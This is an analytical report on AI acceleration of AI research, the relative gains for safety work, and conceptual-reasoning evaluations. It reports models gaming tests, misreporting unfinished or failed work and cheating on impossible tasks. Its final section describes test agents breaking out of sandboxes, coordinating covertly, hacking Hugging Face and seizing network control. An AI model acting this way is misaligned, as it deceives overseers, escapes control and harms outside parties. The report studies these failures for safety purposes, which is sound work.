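Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported a similar poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic had asked about projects they would have worked on regardless, which should exclude most work, such as dashboards, that they did only because they had AI. It still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's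 surveys count the time AI saves on tasks they would never have done by hand. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and its framing.

### What a pile of code implies

Counting output does not rely on people's estimates of their own speed. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company was merging. It called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Human review of the code had also become a bottleneck.

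In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much research the extra code represents. His simplest model is a standard one from economics:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

If researchers write eight times as much code and AI helps with nothing else, their output rises by a factor of 8^β, where β is the share of their time they spent coding before AI. Kwa takes β to be one half, which gives a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

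This model assumes a particular relationship between code and other research work, so Kwa tried others. In one, more code is of little use without more ideas and analysis, so researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. For them to produce eight times as much code, AI must have sped up coding more than twentyfold. In another, code can largely replace other work, so researchers spend nearly all their time coding and a fourfold speedup is enough. Both versions still imply that researchers get between 2.7 and 3.1 times as much done, because the larger speedup goes with less time spent coding.

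The result depends much more on the code's value and how much of the job was coding. The first four rows of the table give Kwa's results, and the last two apply his simplest formula to researchers who spent less of their time coding.

| Assumption | Implied rise in a researcher's output |
|---|---|
| Half of the job was coding, and all code is equally useful | 2.8 times |
| AI also makes the rest of the job 1.3 times as productive | 3.2 times |
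| AI speeds up important code much less than minor code | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
| In addition, AI uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| Only 30 per cent of the job was coding | 1.9 times |
| Only 20 per cent of the job was coding | 1.5 times |

The figure of 1.83 comes from METR's first trial, in which developers wrote more lines of code when they could use AI, but it is very uncertain. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. They might instead write code because it has become fun, or build tools that hardly anyone needs. People at METR, for instance, have built a program that maps all the tasks in a project. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, and some of his colleagues disagree.

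Anthropic has some evidence that AI also helps with research decisions. It deliberately picked 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the same copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A researcher who does not know which kind of moment they are in would therefore gain much less from this advice than the 64 per cent figure suggests.

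Epoch AI, a research group, examined the work of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked three AI models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8 per cent of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained at least 24 hours of work, up from 1 per cent at the end of 2025. The figure for the second quarter of 2025 was 2 per cent, but that comparison is less reliable because it rests on about two working days out of 101.

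On 75% of days in the latest quarter, however, the estimate was below 12 hours. The three models' estimates also varied, and for a typical change the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler.

Anthropic has also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This share is one of three measures the company proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two are how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power.

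The 26 per cent relies on Anthropic's own models to judge who led each piece of work. It is also a share of the work, not a speedup. If people would otherwise have done all of that work themselves, and Claude's part now takes none of their time, they could get through 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much. The real gain could be smaller, because some of the work Claude leads might not have been worth a person's time, or larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

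### From faster researchers to faster progress

Making researchers more productive speeds up AI development by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' productivity raised to the power of 0.55. Researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would then make progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would require about 3.5 times the productivity. This may be why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling its pace of progress, while its staff reported much larger gains in their own productivity.

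By the autumn, the company was closer to that point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and about 15 interviews with its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

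METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. It is more confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is AI doubling the pace of progress.

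METR's result is a rough check on the code counts. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, it has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. By Greenblatt's formula, that corresponds to researchers being about 2.7 times as productive, which is close to what Kwa inferred from the spring's code.

But the amount of code has since grown far beyond that. Infobae reported from Anthropic's securities filing that the company's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Under Kwa's simplest formula, that increase would make researchers nearly seven times as productive, which under Greenblatt's formula would make progress almost three times as fast. Either the extra work had not yet shown up in the models by October, or most of the additional code was much less valuable than the code before it. The second explanation seems more likely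 because code has become so easy to produce. If so, lines of code would be a poor guide to research from here on.

### The missing comparison with safety teams

These figures mostly cover capabilities research or whole companies. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues pointed out the lack of data comparing safety teams with other teams, and considered staff surveys one of the easiest ways to fill the gap. No company or outside group appears to have published such a survey since.

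Safety research could speed up and still fall behind capabilities. If AI makes capabilities advance twice as fast but safety research only 1.5 times as fast, researchers will do a quarter less safety work before each new level of capability than they would have without AI.

Kwa's formula gives one reason to expect a difference. Someone who trains models all day may have spent half their time coding, while someone who studies what would count as evidence of scheming may have spent a fifth. If AI speeds up their coding equally and helps with nothing else, the first becomes 2.8 times as productive and the second only 1.5 times. But the gap depends on the kind of work a researcher does. Many safety researchers mostly run experiments, and they could gain as much as their colleagues in capabilities.

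*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* gives the best account of the difference within one safety project. Its author, who works on a way of breaking a neural network into parts that people can understand, once thought that only dangerously capable AI could speed up safety research tenfold. They changed their mind after noticing how much of their team's time went into a simple loop of training small models with different settings, studying the graphs, adjusting the method and trying again. Many AI agents could run most of that loop. The author estimated that 6 to 12 months of improvements to tools, with no improvement in the models themselves, could make this work three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier.

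Two months later, the author cut the estimate for their current work to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team had moved from toy models, which are tiny networks built for study, to real ones. Training runs that had taken less than an hour now took more than three hours, and the results were harder to interpret. The researchers spent more of their time thinking about which version of the method made sense, and agents could do less of that thinking.

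Agents that save researchers' time speed up research less when training runs are long. Suppose each round of work on a toy model takes one hour of training and four hours of a person's time, and agents cut the person's share to half an hour. A round falls from 5 hours to 1.5, making it 3.3 times as fast. If a real model takes six hours to train, the same help cuts a round from 10 hours to 6.5, making it only about 1.5 times as fast. More computers would let the team run several experiments at once, but the team would still have to wait for each result before deciding what to try next.

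This is one researcher's guess about one project, and they still believed they had originally underestimated how much safe AI could help. But it is a reason to doubt that success on small models, including the ones Anthropic's agents worked with, will carry over to the largest models. Alignment research has to deal with those eventually, and the part that agents speed up most is a smaller share of the work there. The researcher also did not think the potential gains justified pushing AI capabilities ahead and then stopping, because the more momentum AI development has, the longer it takes to stop.

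METR's survey also provides weak evidence that safety research benefits less from AI. METR's own staff, who work on evaluating dangerous AI and so are closer to a safety team than most respondents, reported the smallest gains in value. METR lists differences in the work as one possible explanation, but leans towards another.

### A study that could settle it

A company could start by asking its safety and capabilities teams the same question about value. Both groups would probably overstate their gains, but if they did so by the same factor, the ratio between their answers would still be right. If safety researchers said 2 times, capabilities researchers said 3 times, and both were 50 per cent too high, the true figures would be about 1.3 and 2, which have the same ratio. But safety researchers may be more sceptical about AI's benefits, as METR's staff seem to be, and then the errors would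 not cancel out. METR suggests also asking managers, who may have a more realistic view of what their teams produce.

A trial would be more convincing, and it would not have to take AI away from anyone. Researchers could work for one month with the company's newest model and one month with the previous model, in random order. Most people would object to this much less than to working without AI. The trial would also measure how much a more capable model adds to the help researchers already have, which is what matters most when deciding whether to scale. Senior colleagues who did not know which model someone had used could later judge how much each month's work had contributed.

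Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the new model makes capabilities researchers 1.5 times as productive and safety researchers 1.2 times as productive, and that the value of a person's work typically varies by a factor of about 1.65 from month to month for other reasons. The trial would then need about 160 researchers of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the two gains at the usual significance level, so several companies might have to pool their results. Running the trial for four months on each model instead of one month would reduce this to about 40 of each kind, but both models might be out of date by the end.

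The judges would still have trouble assessing work that is hard to check. They could probably judge the value of a new test or training method within months, but not the value of an argument about which dangers deserve attention.

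## Researchers' experience with conceptual, strategic and forecasting work

A method that halves how often a model lies on a benchmark is of little use until someone works out what the result implies, whether lying was the right problem to study, and how much time is left to study other problems. Answers to these questions are hard to score, so most of the evidence on how well AI helps with them comes from researchers who have tried using it, along with a few recent tests.

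### Why experiments are not enough

Alignment needs philosophy because people formed their concepts for dealing with one another, and AI creates situations that those concepts do not clearly cover. Suppose a company wants its model never to manipulate anyone. Most people agree that a salesman who invents a deadline is manipulating his customer, but they have no settled view about a system that talks to a hundred million people and has learned which true facts, in which order, will change their minds. More data on the system's behaviour would not settle whether this counts as manipulation. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith suggests that such philosophy, especially ethics, may be harder to evaluate than other conceptual research. The right answer may also depend on how humans in particular would extend a concept. If so, an AI could reason well and still reach a conclusion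 its users would reject.

Research strategy determines which dangers get attention first. Forecasting estimates when a dangerous capability will arrive, and so how long a pause would have to last. Epistemics work helps a wider audience of people and institutions reach accurate beliefs about AI risk. For example, an AI might help a regulator who has a week to read a company's safety argument by finding its weakest step. This could be valuable even if AI never contributed a good idea about alignment, because a government that understood the danger could order developers to stop.

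Some philosophers are optimistic about what AI could eventually do in philosophy. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives odds of about 60 per cent that people could, in principle, build AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly. It also argues that AIs are likely to get closer to those answers than humans, partly because philosophy requires no contact with the physical world. These arguments concern what is possible at some unspecified date, and researchers' experience with the models of early 2026 was much less encouraging.

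### Work that looked finished

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes the experience of its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI systems that might act against their developers. Greenblatt often let the models run unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities. He warns that this brings out faults that people see less often when they work closely with a model on ordinary programming.

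In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, added no interruption points and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered had not changed. The model's report presented this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the rewrite, it answered that it had not.

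Another model ran a script to set up some new computers and reported that the job was done, even though the script had failed with error messages. A third built a set of test questions that gave away one of the steps needed to answer them. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, it showed him a tidy sample and didn't mention the flaw. When he asked whether there were any issues, it pointed out the flaw at once. He finds these admissions partly reassuring, since the models did not lie when asked, but they also suggest that the models could have reported the problems and didn't.

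Greenblatt tried to keep the models from stopping early by telling them to overcome that bias and giving them a checklist to complete before they finished. He then made them type a promise that they had completed it before they could finish, and they sometimes typed it when they had not. When a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, they cited time limits that did not exist. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete, largely because it could hold more text at once, but he saw it cheat more often, and well over half the time on some kinds of task. He had moved to harder tasks by then, which may explain part of the increase.

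The models made the least effort on conceptual questions and writing, where no program can test the result, and Greenblatt thinks they barely tried. He suspects the low effort has a partly separate cause from the overselling, which he calls apparent-success-seeking and blames mainly on training. If graders cannot tell good work from work that looks good, a model may score better by quietly skipping the hard part than by attempting it and visibly failing. He thinks the behaviour comes from a jumble of learned habits, not from deliberate sabotage of his work.

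Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but less than one might hope. Reviewers often missed cheating unless Greenblatt told them what kind to look for, and occasionally missed it even then, because the first model's write-up had persuaded them. When agents launched their own reviewers, their instructions sometimes led to a gentler review. Projects that involved cheating could also look better to a reviewer than projects that had achieved more without it. Greenblatt once had a model combine several solutions to a problem, and it did not flag that one of them was blatantly cheating. He found out only when he asked the model, after wasting time refining the combined solution.

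Remedies he tailored to particular faults solved about 80 per cent of one fault and half of another, and they relied on his own judgement about what was going wrong. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, an overview of its work, mentions that recent models appear to care about raising the scores of the agents they work with, as well as their own, which could make AI review even less reliable.

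Greenblatt had expected the models to do better, based on Anthropic's system cards, which report the company's tests of new models. He attributes part of the gap to his unusual way of using the models, and part to Anthropic relying too heavily on its own measures and its staff's experience. He thinks a commercial incentive to understate problems may also have contributed, though he is unsure how misleading the company's account was.

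This is one person's experience, and he chose tasks likely to expose these faults, but others reported similar ones. A programmer commenting on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* complained that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke something and then described the failing test as an old failure, almost always without checking. Another reader pointed to an account by Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who had written a paper with Claude. Schwartz discovered that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make graphs match and had altered an uncertainty band to make it look smoother. Unlike Greenblatt's models, Claude found nothing wrong when he asked it to double-check. He caught the changes because he knew the physics well enough to go through every step himself. People cannot do this when an AI's work goes beyond their understanding.

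### Why safety research may lose more

Sloppy AI work also hinders capabilities researchers, so companies have a commercial reason to fix it. Greenblatt thought in April that the problem was only modestly worse for safety research. He expects the difference to grow, because companies will fix the faults that customers notice, and faults in safety research more often go unnoticed. How much safety research benefits depends on how companies try to reduce sloppiness.

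| How companies might fix sloppy work | What Greenblatt expects it to do for safety research |
|---|---|
| Collect better training data for capabilities tasks that are fairly easy to check | Little, except where safety work resembles ordinary machine learning |
| Make AI extremely good at raising simple scores | Nothing for work that is harder to check |
| Use AI to help people grade tasks on which they largely agree | Some help, but far too little for a handoff |
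| Find general methods that carry good conduct over to unchecked tasks | Most or all of what is needed, unless the AI is scheming |

Sloppiness also narrows the safe-and-useful window by raising its lower edge. If a model wastes half its ability on making poor work look good, a developer needs a more capable model to get the same amount of help. The upper edge stays where it was, because the danger from scheming depends mainly on how capable the model is, whether or not it applies that capability to its work.

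Greenblatt gave a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45 per cent chance that it would be almost gone. In both forecasts he allowed for the tasks getting harder as models improve. But he thought it very likely that something similar would persist on conceptually confusing tasks, where experts often disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing one.

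Greenblatt calls the future he now considers most likely "Slopolis". In it, even highly capable AIs produce poor work that looks good wherever people struggle to check it, and perhaps do not recognise that it is poor. At the beginning of 2025 he had instead expected increasingly sophisticated cheating, which people could often detect afterwards. Though Slopolis sounds less alarming than a world of scheming AIs, handing alignment work off to AIs would go badly there, because it is hard to check how well each generation of AI has been prepared to align the next. He sees few good alternatives to a handoff once AI is capable enough, apart from gaining much more time.

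### The reply from laboratory staff, and newer models

Many people at AI companies take a more favourable view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an essay for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

In the discussion of Greenblatt's essay, a laboratory employee who thought he might be one of its targets explained the position of people like him. A few years earlier, it had seemed plausible that AIs as capable as today's would scheme, pursue harmful goals across many situations or strategically hide their mistakes, but he did not think today's AIs did these things. He saw the faults Greenblatt described as habits learned in training, which are easier to detect and measure than a strategy. He thought safety researchers were putting too much effort into studying scheming, compared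 with helping people judge AI work, and too little into automating alignment research.

Greenblatt agreed with much of this but thought it should change people's minds less. He had never expected models at this level to scheme, and in retrospect put the chance at about 2 per cent, so he learned little from finding no scheming. He had also come to think that reducing the risk at a given level of capability was technically easier than he had believed, but that companies would handle it worse. The two men agreed on the most important point for the plan to use near-dangerous systems. The employee wrote that he did not think current AIs were aligned enough to automate alignment research, and that the essay had persuaded him their faults were more common than he had realised.

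Later models improved on some of these faults. A user in the same discussion tried Claude Opus 4.7, released a few days after the essay, and found it less prone to doing only part of a job. This fits Greenblatt's expectation that the most noticeable faults would improve first. He guessed from published information that Claude Mythos Preview was somewhat better behaved than its predecessors. But it still cheated on about 20 per cent of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much as they had. Redwood Research found that OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.6 Sol also appeared to reward-hack because doing so raised its score.

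### Proofs and forecasts

Mathematical proofs are at the opposite extreme from conceptual work, because a computer can check every step. Greenblatt argues that AI research shares some of the features that make mathematics suitable for AI. In the podcast interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI research may even be easier to train for in one respect. A mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is nearly complete, but a researcher who wants to train a model twice as fast can see when they are halfway there. Separate improvements also tend to add up. He thought AIs could already match mediocre machine-learning researchers, although mediocre researchers are not much help.

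Patel replied that AI had settled particular mathematical questions but had not invented anything like group theory, a new way of thinking about symmetry. Greenblatt thought the difference was one of degree and that AI was moving steadily towards the harder work. He also thought machine learning needed fewer deep ideas than mathematics. If so, AI would help capabilities research more than the parts of alignment that still lack the right concepts.

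Research strategy also requires judging how much one knows. Greenblatt almost never saw a model express doubt, unprompted, about whether it had done a job well. A tester could count how often a model guessed wrong on factual questions when it could have answered "I don't know", but nobody could calculate how often it should have expressed doubt about a question of research strategy.

Forecasts are easier to assess than philosophy because they can be checked against what happens. A developer could train a model on thousands of questions about elections and prices, then test it on new ones a few months later. It could assess strategic advice similarly, by recording the model's recommendations and checking six months later whether its predictions held. But the outcomes of the forecasts that matter most for alignment become known late, or not at all. Nobody can wait to see whether a system would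 take over a company's network before deciding whether to deploy it there. A good record on elections would be only indirect evidence of good judgement about takeover risk, and by the time a six-month forecast can be checked, the developer may be using a different model.

### A score for conceptual reasoning

Researchers at Redwood and Anthropic have tried to measure the skill directly. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, define conceptual reasoning as reasoning about questions that offer little evidence and no practical way to verify an answer, so that people must rely on argument. Their index combines three tests:

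- The largest, with 60 per cent of the weight, asks a model to rate objections to short texts on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk. The researchers compare its ratings with those of human experts. The test contains 1,461 objections to 560 texts.
- Another, with 20 per cent, checks whether a model's probabilities and preferences are consistent. If one copy of a model puts the chance of an international AI treaty at 30 per cent, another copy should not give 35 per cent to a treaty that countries also obey.
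- The last 20 per cent comes from 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, many about situations in which a model deals with copies of itself or with accurate predictions of its own behaviour.

A score of 0 means random guessing. Because experts disagree somewhat, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge of arguments would score only about 85 on the first test. The practical maximum for the whole index is therefore

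0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, at 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected the main test to stop distinguishing the best models in about a year.

These results are better than Greenblatt's experience would suggest, but the tests are much less demanding. A model that uses detailed instructions to rate a short objection does not have to choose a problem, notice that its approach is failing or admit that a month's work produced nothing useful. So far, the index measures only how well models judge arguments, not how well they construct them. Cooper and colleagues themselves cite METR's finding from early 2026 that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. METR contrasted this with anecdotes suggesting that agents were exceptionally strong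 on problems where it is easy to check progress and try many approaches.

The tests also have trouble detecting the errors that matter most for safety. One researcher rated nearly all the objections, and others independently rated some of them. Their ratings agreed well, but if the raters shared a mistaken view, a model that copied it would score higher than one that avoided it. Forecasts can also be consistent without being accurate. A model that gave every event a 50 per cent chance would pass the consistency check in the treaty example.

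### Whether to improve it deliberately

The researchers who built the index also want models to do better on it. The MATS research fellowship notice *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* describes much of the work as building datasets or trying out training ideas to see whether scores rise. On the funding site Manifund, the team wrote that it expected conceptual research to help safety more than capabilities. Cooper and colleagues argue that once AI does risk-reducing work as well as human experts, its output may far exceed what people produce unaided, so it is important that AI reaches this level before the most dangerous capabilities arrive.

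Supporters also want to make a handoff less risky. If developers must eventually let AI direct safety research, it would be safer to hand that work to a less capable system. Improving AI's conceptual skill without improving everything else might let them do this earlier, while systems are less capable. It would also widen the range of research that AI can help with, which mattered more than speed in the break-even example.

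#### Would it speed up capabilities?

Critics answer that poor judgement and unreliability on open-ended tasks also hold back capabilities research. They point out that asking a model to think step by step once looked like a harmless way to get better answers, and it encouraged companies to develop today's reasoning models. A method that made AI good at philosophy might spread in the same way. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* had already suggested that if poor work that looks good is the main danger, capabilities and alignment researchers have converging interests, which helps anyone who wants better tools but makes it harder to help only one side.

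Supporters reply that step-by-step reasoning was an exception. Training on one subject usually helps only a little with others, unless a company does it on an enormous scale. People building a decision-theory dataset saw older Claude models justify a choice by claiming that 0 is greater than 1, a mistake they did not remember seeing in the models' mathematics. A few suitable examples might fix such mistakes in philosophy without making the models better at mathematics. Capabilities teams can already train directly on research tasks that a computer can score, so they have less to gain from a model that is better at philosophy.

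Critics find it suspicious that the same people expect easy progress in conceptual reasoning but not in capabilities. Both expectations can be right if companies have neglected philosophy. Similarly, a speaker of a rare language could greatly improve a model's command of that language without advancing AI in general. Several companies' best models on other benchmarks did not score highest on the conceptual reasoning index, so the skills are at least partly separate. But scores on the index also rose steadily as companies released more capable models, so much of the improvement may come with general progress.

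Suppose a dangerous level of capability is 24 months away, and a project makes conceptual safety research 50 per cent faster and capabilities research 5 per cent faster. The dangerous level then arrives in about 23 months, but in that time researchers do as much conceptual work as they would otherwise have done in 34. People whose work AI can't speed up, such as those negotiating a treaty or trying to pass a law, lose about a month. If capabilities research speeds up by 30 per cent instead, researchers still gain nearly four months' worth of conceptual work, but the negotiators lose five and a half months. In that case, whether the project is worthwhile depends on how much one expects negotiations to achieve.

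Epistemics work raises a similar dispute. Supporters think an AI that could judge whether the world needs a pause would help whichever side was right. Critics expect AI companies to have the best models and the most computing power, and to use them to argue against a pause.

Greenblatt takes a middle position. He thinks safety researchers should concentrate on the tasks that are hardest to check and leave the companies to fix sloppy programming, since fixing it would mostly help them sell more. He also thinks it is promising to push companies to shift effort from raw capabilities to reducing sloppiness.

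#### Would it make scheming more likely?

Another objection is that weak conceptual reasoning helps keep current AIs safe. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that models are already somewhat misaligned, and that this weakness does much to keep their faults from turning into scheming. A model with a vague drive to look successful might need to reason well about itself and its situation to turn that drive into a long-term plan. If so, improving conceptual reasoning would make scheming appear earlier relative to other abilities, and people would get less useful work out of AI before it became dangerous.

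The team at Redwood, whose essay williawa is answering, acknowledges this risk and calls it "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but expects better conceptual reasoning to help safety more than it helps scheming. Neither side has measured the effect. Researchers could start by improving conceptual reasoning in some copies of a small model and not others, then testing whether the improved copies were more likely to scheme. But the small model might be too weak to scheme either way, so a reassuring result would provide little evidence about a larger one. Scores are also rising steadily, so companies may run this risk even if safety researchers abandon the project.

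#### Is the missing ingredient skill or trustworthiness?

A brilliant AI philosopher would be of limited use if people could not trust it. Critics therefore expect a lack of trustworthiness to delay handing research over to AI more than a lack of competence will, and they think competence will come with more capable models anyway. They would rather work on alignment directly, for example by making models less able to recognise tests. Supporters answer that the two problems overlap, because making an AI grader harder to fool is ordinary capabilities work that also removes a reason for models to produce work that only looks good.

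Greenblatt's examples mostly suggest a lack of effort or candour, because his models could often identify a flaw as soon as he asked. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues seem to have lacked judgement as well, since they could not tell fatal objections from trivial ones. In the discussion of Greenblatt's essay, Wei Dai warned that lack of skill may be the more serious problem because it is harder to notice. Users can tell when an AI skips half a job. If companies fixed that, an AI might sincerely try to solve a difficult alignment problem and produce a wrong answer that convinces both itself and its users.

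Philosophical competence may also conflict with alignment. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that a philosophically competent AI would doubt whether it should be highly certain about aligning with humans, and might learn to hide that doubt. Humans are not very good at philosophy or strategy, so an AI that accepted their corrections would often accept mistakes on important questions. If an AI resisted correction, its developers would have to decide whether it was misaligned or had noticed something they had missed, and they would probably need the AI's help to tell.

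## How safety judgements about real systems have held up

In July 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that AI agents in one of its tests had been attacking outsiders over the internet. Both organisations had judged these tests safe to run. Their investigations let us compare what people expected of the systems with what the systems did.

### What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

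OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into computer systems. Each agent was given software with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to see everything they could do. Most of the agents that caused the trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. About 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public with safeguards.

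Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but some that were stuck found a way to leave notes for each other through an internal service that supplied them with software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. Under their instructions, only the specified weakness counted, and they had read a published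 paper on the test, so they believed a grader would check how they obtained the flag. They spent days looking for ways to make the cheating look legitimate.

This search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents got onto the internet, found login details that people had exposed there, and broke in. About 700 agents joined the attack, mostly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

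The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data, according to a longer technical report from OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models or datasets on its site. A few days later, agents also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research network.

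Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that what others were doing was "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another hesitated, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" and set a deadline. But METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in.

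### What OpenAI had believed

OpenAI had tested its sandbox and was relying on it to contain the model whether or not the model was aligned. The company's account of the preceding weeks shows several chances people had to learn that the sandbox was failing.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, an agent used an improvised message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
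| 27 June | A security alert led to agents in ExploitGym using the software service as a message board and a way into the network | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the service | Staff took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The service was running again with these repairs | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
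| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an AI agent system | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to stolen login details that matched those Hugging Face had lost | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible |

The decision of 7 July is the easiest to assess. Staff, who knew that agents had broken into the service, repaired the faults they had found and concluded that the tests could continue. By early 8 July, agents were back on the internet by another route.

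Bowkis and colleagues worry about assessments that look convincing because nobody can see the errors in them. OpenAI made a more ordinary mistake. One team had seen the message board in May and other staff linked it to the test in June, but the people responsible in July did not understand what it meant. A better alignment test would not have fixed that, but a rule to stop the run after any unauthorised contact between agents until someone explains it might have. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

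Training records contained other evidence, but nobody had examined them in the right way. After the incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to reread the model's written reasoning from training and found that complex cheating, attempts to probe the surrounding computers and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had all increased as training went on. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a program it could not see broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that the company may have reinforced some of the behaviour that later surprised it.

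OpenAI is somewhat reassured by its safeguards for customers, which it had not applied to this test. The instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team over a day before the break-in. Both findings suggest that the company had useful tools and failed to use them where the danger was greatest.

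These results may not carry over to the next incident. OpenAI studied this incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the monitors ought to do well on it. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent started the main message board. In October 2026, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported gaps in the monitoring that OpenAI had used for its internal agents in July.

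### An investigation that needed the model it was investigating

METR's inquiry is an example of AI helping with safety research, and of the trouble that brings. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words long. The researchers could not read all the records, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing. METR judged that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI.

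GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-sounding description, the analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. A second analyst suggested that the first had made the episode sound too serious, because the other agents had approved it. Analysts also overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two datasets. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

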